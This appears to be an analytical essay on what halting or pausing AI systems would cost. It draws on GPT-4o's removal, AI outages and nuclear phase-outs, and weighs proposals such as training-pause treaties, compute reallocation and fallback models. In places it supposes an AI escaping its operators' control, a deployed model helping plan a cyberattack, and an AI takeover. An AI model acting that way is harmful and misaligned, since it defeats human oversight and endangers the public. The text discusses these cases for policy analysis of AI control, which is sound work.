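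OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's popularity, because only paying subscribers had regained access to it. Even 0.1% of several hundred million users is several hundred thousand people. But the six months between the two removals had given users time to switch and OpenAI time to improve the replacement, much as the Pentagon's phase-out gave units time to stop using Claude.

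### Whether the cost is highest at the start

| | Italy's block | Outages | First removal of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of loss | Overnight | Immediate, though trading fell only after half an hour | Immediate |
| Speed of recovery | Within two days or three weeks, depending on the study, with a possible relapse | Hours, when the service returned | Days, when the model returned |
| Substitutes | VPNs and a paid coding assistant | Waiting, or another chatbot | A newer model in the same app |

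The earlier illustration assumed that a halt does the most harm in its first month and less as users find substitutes. Only the Italian case lasted long enough to test this, and it partly supports the assumption. Output had almost recovered by the third week, much sooner than the illustration assumed.

But some of that recovery probably came from people getting around the block, which would not work in a real halt. A VPN lets people reach a service that is still running in another country, but not a model that the developer has switched off. A halt that users could get around would not remove the danger.

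GPT-4o came back too soon for anyone to see how quickly its users would have adapted to losing it. Users were angry immediately, but some calmed down as soon as they could use the older models again. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases one Reddit user who called GPT-5 a disaster but found life bearable again after discovering that the older models were still available in the settings.

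The outages suggest that the harm from a halt follows a different pattern in the first hours, rising before it falls. Users can finish what they have started and put off the rest, so the harm may peak days into a halt, once the postponed work is due and before anyone has found a good substitute.

### A long halt of every service

A short interruption does little harm partly because people can postpone tasks until it ends. Suppose 80% of a user's tasks can wait up to a week and the rest can't wait at all. A one-day outage disrupts only 20% of that day's tasks. A four-week halt disrupts all the tasks from the first three weeks and 20% of those from the last week. The halt is 28 times as long as the outage but disrupts 112 times as much work. Multiplying the harm from a one-day outage by the number of days in a halt could therefore greatly underestimate the harm from the halt.

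A small experiment came closer to a halt of every service. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without any large language model for four working days. They delayed some tasks, dropped others and accepted lower standards, for example by emailing a professor in imperfect English. One planned to catch up on the postponed work once the study was over. Another would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

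The participants also saw some benefits. They understood their work better, felt it was more their own, and in some cases got more useful help from other people than they usually got from AI. They thought they were at a disadvantage because everybody else still had AI, but that disadvantage would shrink if everybody stopped together.

One participant in the study normally switched from ChatGPT to Grok for another opinion. If every AI service were halted, users could not do that, and many of the people they turned to for help would have lost their own AI tools too.

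In other ways, a long halt could be easier than short interruptions suggest. Companies don't hire staff or rewrite their manuals because ChatGPT is down for two hours, but they would have reason to do both if they expected to be without it for a year, and the monthly loss might then fall. Such adjustments take far longer than any of these interruptions lasted, so the closest precedents come from other technologies that countries have shut down for years, such as nuclear power.

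## Nuclear power in Austria, Germany and Japan

No country has switched off an AI system it relied on and left it off for years, so nobody has measured the resulting losses. Economists have measured the losses from giving up nuclear power, which three countries did at different stages. Austria finished a reactor but never started it, Germany closed 17 working reactors over 12 years, and Japan shut down its whole fleet in about 14 months. Fear of accidents played a large part in all three decisions, so they resemble a safety halt more than the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic does.

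### Austria's unused reactor

Austria began building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, in 1972. Planners expected it to supply about a tenth of the country's electricity. When it was ready, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum on whether to start it. On November 5, 1978, 50.5% of voters said no, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Some of them may have been voting against Kreisky, who had said he would resign if he lost. He stayed in office and won the next election.

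Parliament banned nuclear power stations that December. The owners hoped politicians would change their minds, so they kept most of the staff and maintained the plant for seven more years. According to the German weekly Jungle World, construction had cost 5.2 billion schillings, but the total had reached at least 14 billion (about €1 billion) by March 1985, when the owners gave up.

The construction money was a sunk cost by the time of the vote. By voting no, Austria gave up the electricity the plant would have produced, which nobody was using yet. The country had time to arrange other supplies, and a coal and gas power station opened nearby in the mid-1980s with many of the same technicians. Nobody seems to have estimated the harm from its pollution.

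The company that owned Zwentendorf demanded about 7.2 billion schillings in compensation. Austria's constitutional court had held in 1983 that the ban was not an expropriation in the strict sense, because the company still owned its land and buildings. In October 1985 the supreme court (Oberster Gerichtshof) asked the constitutional court to review the ban again, objecting that one company was bearing the whole burden of a law meant to benefit everybody (*TE OGH 1985/10/15 4Ob513/84*). An AI developer could make the same argument if a government stopped its model for the public's safety.

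Zwentendorf resembles a model that a developer trains and then never releases. The plant's owners lost a great deal, but no household had to change anything.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power before 2011. One government had agreed to close every reactor by 2022, but a later one had extended the lives of some into the 2030s. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. In the following weeks, an estimated 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power. The government took eight older reactors offline almost immediately and never let them restart. The other nine closed in stages, the last in 2023.

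To estimate the cost, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, compared what German power plants would have produced with and without the reactor closures. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of the plants, electricity demand, weather and fuel prices, then used it to predict each plant's hourly output in both cases up to the end of 2017. The table gives the average differences in terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) a year. The figure for lignite, a soft brown coal, comes from Winters's summary of the results in *The Unintended Consequences*.

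| Source of electricity | Change caused by the phase-out |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | +28.5 |
| Net imports | +10.2 |
| Gas | +8.3 |
| Lignite | +6.1 |

Germany remained a net exporter of electricity throughout, so the rise in net imports means that its net exports fell. Wholesale prices were only 3.9% higher than they would have been without the phase-out. Most of the harm came from burning more coal. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out cost $12.2 billion a year in total, including $8.7 billion for those deaths.

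Jarvis and colleagues extended the study to 2019 in the published version, which gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Deaths from pollution still account for most of that cost.

The main weakness of these estimates is that nobody can observe the deaths directly. Economists infer them from emissions and multiply by the value they put on a life. In the 2020 version, lowering that value from $7.9 million to $3 million cut the total cost from $12.2 billion to $6.4 billion. A second method, based on readings from pollution monitors near the power plants, produced a dollar figure for the deaths about half as large as the emissions-based one.

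The result also depends on what would have replaced the reactors. If the phase-out led Germany to build wind and solar power faster, the 2020 estimate falls to $10.4 billion. By contrast, in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet attributes about 24,000 early deaths to the extra coal burning. That averages 1,600 a year over the 15 years since Fukushima.

Jarvis and colleagues weighed the cost of the phase-out against that of another Fukushima, which they put at up to $750 billion. They assumed that the phase-out brought the closures forward by about ten years and so reduced the danger over 21 years. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out would pay for itself only if Germany otherwise had at least a 33% chance of such an accident in that time. At €3 billion a year, the bottom of the published range, the chance would have to be roughly 10%.

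The actual risk was probably much lower. The researchers cite an estimate by Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette that the world has an even chance of an accident on that scale every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if they were about as safe as average, its risk over 21 years was 1% or less. A government would have to be very risk-averse to prefer a certain moderate loss to such a small chance of an enormous one.

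The phase-out lowered the annual operating profits of Germany's nuclear plants by $1.6 billion, or 35%, and raised those of its hard coal plants by 64%. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil-fuel plants, which offset some of their losses and may have weakened their opposition. An AI company can similarly limit its losses by moving customers to an older model of its own, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5.

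### Japan's shutdown

Japan had 54 reactors in March 2011, and they produced about 30% of its electricity. By May 2012, none were running. Power companies imported more fuel and restarted old coal, gas and oil plants. The share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% in four years. Japan's economy ministry put the cost of replacing the nuclear power at 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of the country's economic output.

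Households paid for part of this through their bills. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, compared regions that had relied on nuclear power to different degrees:

| Region | Nuclear share before the accident | Rise in household price, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
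| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

How much electricity prices rose also depended on the replacement fuel. Hokuriku and Shikoku had both relied heavily on nuclear power, but their prices rose little, partly because they switched mostly to coal, which was cheaper than oil.

Each power company needed the government's permission to raise its prices, so prices jumped at different times in different regions. Neidell and colleagues used these differences in timing to study 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Most Japanese homes use electric air conditioners for heating as well as cooling. They found that households cut back on electricity a month or two after prices rose, especially in winter, and that deaths during very cold weather increased.

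The researchers attribute at least 1,280 deaths in those cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher electricity prices. Because the cities held 28% of Japan's population, the researchers put the national figure at more than 4,500. For comparison, they cite a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill about 130 people.

That comparison makes the shutdown look worse than it should. The figure of 130 deaths covers only radiation and leaves out any deaths caused by the evacuation of about 160,000 people. Closing the other reactors also could not undo the Fukushima accident, so the shutdown deaths should be weighed against the deaths from future accidents that the closures might have prevented, which nobody can count.

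The shutdown may not have caused every death from higher prices. Prices rose 14% even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, and oil was expensive in those years. The government could also have prevented some of the deaths by subsidising winter heating. But the estimate may be too low in that it covers deaths from cold and not from the pollution of the extra fossil-fuel plants.

Restarting Japan's reactors has taken far longer than stopping them. The first to return under stricter safety rules did so in August 2015, and only 15 of the 54 had restarted by June 2026, according to Yamaguchi's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026). One of them, at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, restarted early in 2026 and was helping to meet demand during a global oil crisis. The operator has since delayed restarting another reactor there by more than a year because a required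 anti-terrorism facility is behind schedule, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

Japan's nuclear output had recovered to 101 terawatt-hours by 2025, according to Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026), which projects only 123 terawatt-hours by 2035. A developer could restart a halted AI model much faster, although new safety rules and public distrust could delay a restart there too.

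### Dependence, speed and lasting costs

Germany and Japan, unlike Austria, had to replace power that people were already using. The two countries had relied on nuclear power to a similar degree, so the difference between them has more to do with how much nuclear capacity they closed and how fast.

Germany's closures removed about 9% of its electricity supply on average up to 2017, and Japan's removed about 30%. Replacing the power raised German operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, or about 0.04% of economic output, compared with 0.65% in Japan. Japan lost about three times as large a share of its electricity but paid about 15 times as much relative to the size of its economy. Some of that gap arose because Germany could trade electricity with its neighbours, while Japan had to ship in fuel when oil cost more than $100 a barrel. Three countries are too few to separate these causes, but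 the pattern fits the idea that a sudden, complete stop costs more than a gradual one.

In the earlier illustration of how losses change over time, the monthly loss from a halt almost disappeared within a year as users found substitutes, but these cases suggest a slower recovery. In Germany, the extra coal burning and higher prices lasted at least until 2019. In Japan, household prices rose for four years, partly because power companies had to try to cut their own costs before asking for an increase. Users in both countries found substitutes quickly, but the substitutes were more expensive or more harmful than what they replaced.

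### Why an expensive shutdown was popular

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. The danger of nuclear power was easier to see than the harm from phasing it out. Everybody had seen the accident at Fukushima, and many Germans remembered the fallout from Chernobyl in 1986, but nobody could say which deaths were due to the extra coal smoke. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) gives this as one reason for the policy's popularity, along with Germany's long anti-nuclear tradition and a lack of information about the costs and benefits. The argument that a halt would be unpopular relies on the opposite case, in which the people harmed can see their loss but the people protected cannot see their gain.

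The harm was hard to see largely because other power plants replaced the lost electricity. If German homes had lost power whenever a reactor closed, the phase-out would probably have lost support quickly. Instead, people paid slightly higher bills and faced a slightly higher risk of dying from polluted air. Japanese families could see their bills rise, but few would have blamed a grandparent's death in a cold winter on a reactor closure.

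A country might therefore accept an AI halt more readily if a working substitute hid most of the loss, even if the halt did great harm overall. Public support would then be poor evidence that the halt was worth it. People might also reject a worthwhile halt, since those who have never seen an AI catastrophe may underrate the danger as easily as Germans overrated the risk from their reactors.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

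The danger from a reactor is mainly local. Fallout can cross borders, as it did after Chernobyl, but a country that closes its own reactors removes much of the danger to its people, whatever its neighbours do. Austria kept Zwentendorf closed while neighbouring Germany went on running reactors. An AI system that escaped its operators' control could do as much harm abroad as at home, so one country's halt might do little to protect its people.

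Other countries also gained little when Germany or Japan stopped. They sold some extra electricity and fuel, but no rival could use its own reactors to overtake Germany in technology or war, so the rival's gain (g) in the payoff model was close to zero. The three countries' experience is therefore evidence about the stopping cost, but not about whether rivals would stop together.

Households depended on electricity, whether or not it came from reactors. Heaters run equally well on power from coal or uranium, so customers didn't have to learn anything or rebuild their equipment. Old fossil-fuel plants were also available, as were the staff to run them. A hospital that lost its AI system might not have a similar backup.

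## Proposals that make a pause or a halt cheaper

German households barely noticed the loss of their reactors because other power stations supplied the electricity instead. Several proposals for AI also aim to limit the disruption from stopping. Some would stop only the training of new models, which nobody depends on yet. Others would keep a substitute ready for when an operator switches a system off. Most lower the stopping cost (c) in the payoff model, but some also raise the rival's gain (g).

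### Stopping training and leaving existing systems on

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for a long pause, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it worldwide. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would rule out training another model with that much computation. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre.

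Scher and colleagues call this a halt, but it is a pause in the sense used here because people could keep using existing models. Barnett (2026) defends this exemption for inference in *The Closing Window*, arguing that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous and that keeping them available makes restraint less burdensome and more popular. In the worked example, the exemption roughly corresponds to lowering the stopping cost from 7 to 1, which changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game.

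The treaty would still have major drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that it would mean forgoing useful new AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and imposing losses on industry and financial markets.

The pause might also last for decades. In the earlier illustration, its monthly cost rose by one unit every month, so the agreement stopped being an assurance game after five months. After ten years the monthly cost would be 120, and the second-stop benefit (b2) would have to be above 123, instead of 8, to preserve the assurance game. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should motivate governments, which amounts to a very large b2. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller would find the pause harder to justify with each year.

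A limit on computing power also weakens as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anybody could then train it without approval. At the fastest rate, this would happen in just over one year. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

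### The same chips can serve customers and train models

Keeping the chips that serve customers lowers c but raises g, because the same chips can train models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty could quickly turn its data centres over to training. If the coalition instead scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everybody would lose today's AI.

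Chips that can run models but can't train them efficiently would ease this conflict. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that such chips need significant further work. They also describe an agreement to stop making new AI chips. Rivals could easily check that chip factories were idle, and no user would lose a service. But the agreement would work only if the world doesn't already have enough chips to build a dangerous model, so each year of production makes it less useful.

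A pause in training can turn into a halt if rivals can't verify it. To verify a pause, inspectors need to tell whether a chip is training a model or running one. Barnett writes that if states don't trust the monitoring, they might as a last resort power off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm they are off. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, also warns that without preparation, the United States and China might each have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time.

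According to Barnett and colleagues, regular data centre inspections face no technological hurdles, but controls built into the chips themselves did not even have working prototypes in 2025. Developing these controls before a pause would lower the cost of stopping, because fewer chips would have to be shut down.

### When a dangerous model already exists

Restricting training does little good once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100 chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty could hold such a model.

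States couldn't prove to each other that they had deleted a model. Ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, and the developer could have hidden another copy. Governments would therefore have to monitor inference, even on small clusters, and restrict what people could run. These restrictions would make a pause more disruptive, bringing its effects closer to those of a halt.

This is why Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains such a model, but someone may already have trained one. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes any model that can substantially help build a dangerous successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If current models meet Barnett's definition, a pause that leaves them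 running will reduce risk less than the treaty's drafters intended.

### Moving computing power from research to customers

A company that stops training loses money if its chips sit idle, but it can use them to serve customers instead. The AI Futures Project built its August proposal on this option. In the simplest version, the US government would make companies use all their computing power for outside customers, which would amount to a pause. A version meant to last longer would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would gain little by passing off product research as safety work, because they would have to publish their safety research and competitors would get the results for free.

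In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a more detailed plan for the same group. Each company would log every job that its chips run, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. It would then move computing power away from research that makes models more capable. They illustrate the shift with an example company, whose published shares do not add up to exactly 100%:

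| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the first category at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The example company's cut would still leave it above that cap, so the delay would be shorter. Larsen and Dean think even a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

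In the payoff model, income from the extra service lowers c. If a company loses 1 unit in forgone improvement during a pause and earns 0.5 from the extra service, c is 0.5. c probably wouldn't fall to zero, because companies can already move chips from research to customers, and if they don't, they presumably expect the research to be worth more. Prices might also fall if every company tried to sell 2.7 times as much service at once.

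The audits would help by shortening the time during which a company could cheat undetected. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that time determines whether an agreement holds. But auditors would have to watch for research disguised as customer service. For example, a developer could sell an outside firm access to its AI, then buy back the training data the firm generates with it. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations.

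There is also a danger that companies will return all their chips to research at once when the agreement ends. Progress might then be faster than if they had never slowed down.

### Whether more service now makes a later halt harder

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a form of pacing that would move resources towards inference and new applications if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. One aim is greater use of AI, but serving more customers could make a later halt much more disruptive.

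In Larsen and Dean's example, service to customers grows by a factor of 2.7. If the cost of a halt grew in proportion, it would rise from 7 to about 19 in the worked example, well above the level of about 10 where deadlock begins. If only a quarter of the extra use turned into dependence, the cost would still reach that level.

Slower progress has the opposite effect, because when an operator halts its newest model, users lose the difference between that model and the next best one they can use, and this difference is smaller if models improve slowly. Customers might also have come to depend just as heavily on the more capable models that companies would have built without the reallocation. Nobody has measured these effects, so it isn't clear which is larger.

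Companies could limit the problem by selling the extra capacity for work that can wait. A research group that runs analyses overnight would lose little in a week without AI, but a hospital using the same capacity to monitor patients could not manage without it for an hour.

### Slowing down without pausing

Pacing the Frontier, the AI employees' open letter of summer 2026, did not ask for an immediate pause. Amodei took a similar position in September, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China.

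At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, which in the payoff model is a worry about the lone stopper's loss (l). He also expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely, so in his view c is large and b1 and b2 are small. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that companies couldn't build AI safely.

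The worry about authoritarian states is an argument against pausing alone, but a much weaker one against a joint pause if China's compliance could be verified. In January, Amodei agreed that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined, so he may now be objecting mainly to a pause that nobody could enforce.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It kept its current models available and moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as safety research, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

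Critics found this far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. A 14-day waiting period for every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day period would postpone it by about two months. These figures come from a forecasting model and are very uncertain.

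Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements could be right. Anthropic's next product may reach customers six weeks late while the arrival of dangerous AI hardly changes, in which case the delay hurts the company and adds very little safety.

Outsiders also can't be sure how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The same doubt applied to OpenAI's pauses.

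Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the only safe option is to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the race so that competitors copy its safety practices. He argues that those practices are inadequate and that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race.

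Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as he could without losing. This is a sensible way to open an assurance game if a country loses little at first by pausing alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, while Scher and colleagues put it at around six months in 2025. The United States would therefore have some months to find out whether China would join, but it would lose much of its lead if China refused.

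A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued against one company stopping alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if a careful company builds it first, but only 60% if anyone else does. The careful company then makes things worse by dropping out. The argument depends on the others carrying on, and Lifland wants to test whether they would.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, which is longer than the American lead could last. If he is right, a slowdown by American companies alone can't be enough.

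The AI Futures Project also considered limiting the danger directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government might require the company to keep it below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would raise b1 and b2 in the company's own calculations, because it would have to count harm to everybody, not just to itself. The company would then have a reason to switch off a misbehaving model, whereas a cap on research computing only slows the development of the model's successor. But the assessors would have to make contested judgements under pressure from the companies, and by December the group favoured computing caps for the time being.

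### Keeping a fallback ready

If the danger comes from a system already in service, developers and customers can prepare a fallback. Suppose a developer learns that its newest model, which many firms use to watch their networks for intruders, is helping to plan an attack. The developer sends the firms' requests to an older model that it trusts, with instructions adapted to that model, and the firms put human security staff on call as an extra check. The new model returns once engineers have fixed the fault. These steps work quickly only if the developer and the firms have planned and practised them.

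A fallback lowers c by the share of the work it can take over. The table starts with a halt that would cost 12 without a fallback and leaves everything else in the worked example unchanged:

| Share of the loss avoided | Remaining stopping cost | Game | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Deadlock | – |
| 25% | 9 | Prisoner's dilemma | – |
| 50% | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma | – |
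| 75% | 3 | Assurance game | 67% |
| 90% | 1.2 | Assurance game | 37% |

A mediocre fallback may therefore not be enough to get rivals to stop together. But if someone can enforce a joint halt, even a fallback that covers half the work makes the halt worthwhile. A fallback from the same developer can also lower l, because fewer customers leave for a competitor.

The older model has to be safe itself. It may share the fault if the developer trained it in a similar way, and a joint halt on every model above a certain capability might cover it too. Some users would then need a much weaker model or a procedure without AI, and either would offset less of the loss.

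California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required half of this arrangement. Developers of the largest models would have had to be able to shut them down promptly and, when doing so, to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how people used them. The bill would not have required developers or their customers to keep a fallback, and a developer might even have used the infrastructure clause to justify leaving a dangerous model running.

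Routing services such as OpenRouter already let customers list backup models, and the service tries the next one if the first fails. This works well when one developer has an outage, but staff still need retraining, which was the slow part for the Pentagon.

### Who pays for fallbacks, and whether they work

Fallbacks cost money every year, while a halt may never come. Suppose a halt has a 5% chance in any year and a fallback would save a customer 9 units if it happened. The customer should pay at most 0.45 units a year to keep one. If hardly anyone has a fallback, a halt would be so disruptive that governments avoid it. Nobody then expects a halt, so customers have even less reason to prepare.

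No single customer can change this, since one more fallback hardly reduces the disruption from halting a system that thousands of firms use. Each customer does better by leaving the expense to others, as in Olson's large groups. A government could change this by requiring fallbacks wherever a failure would endanger the public, as it already requires hospitals to have backup power. Developers could cover part of the expense by keeping older models available, which is cheaper than having every customer build a substitute.

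A fallback that nobody has tried may not work. American hospitals generally have to run their emergency generators for at least 30 minutes every month. Users of AI could use their fallback for an hour every month. With such drills, the Department of Health and Human Services would have learned what depended on Claude before it began cutting off access. Drills would also give staff regular practice working without the model.

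Reducing what operators lose by stopping could also tempt them to take more risks. Suppose a new model would earn its operator 5 units but has a 50% chance of needing to be halted. If the operator would lose 12 units in a halt, the expected loss is 6, so it doesn't release the model. If a fallback cuts the loss from a halt to 3 units, the expected loss is 1.5, so the operator releases the model. The public is worse off if the halt then comes too late to prevent serious harm.

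Having a fallback probably does little at present to tempt developers into releasing riskier models. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking ability, not because it would be difficult to withdraw. If developers would release a risky model either way, a fallback makes everyone safer. A regulator could require both a fallback and tests before release, so that developers don't use one as an excuse to skip the other.

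### Keeping the most capable models inside the company

The public can't come to depend on a model it never uses. Mills (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. More than two dozen sources described internal models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether.

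The public would lose almost nothing if such a model were halted. But a spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved an unreleased model. Secrecy also makes agreements between rivals harder, because competitors can't easily check that a company has switched off an internal model. A company that secretly kept using one for research could gain a large lead, so g may be higher than for a public product.

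The company can become dependent too. The AI Futures Project uses the term "Automated Coder" for the stage at which AI companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for reaching that stage range from 2027 to 2030. A company at that stage would lose a great deal by switching off its internal models, even if no customer had ever used them, and the people deciding on the halt would be the ones who suffered most from it.

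Another of the group's proposals would limit this kind of dependence. After they finished training a model, companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, before using it for AI research. Their engineers would then be used to working without the newest model, so switching it off would barely interrupt their research.
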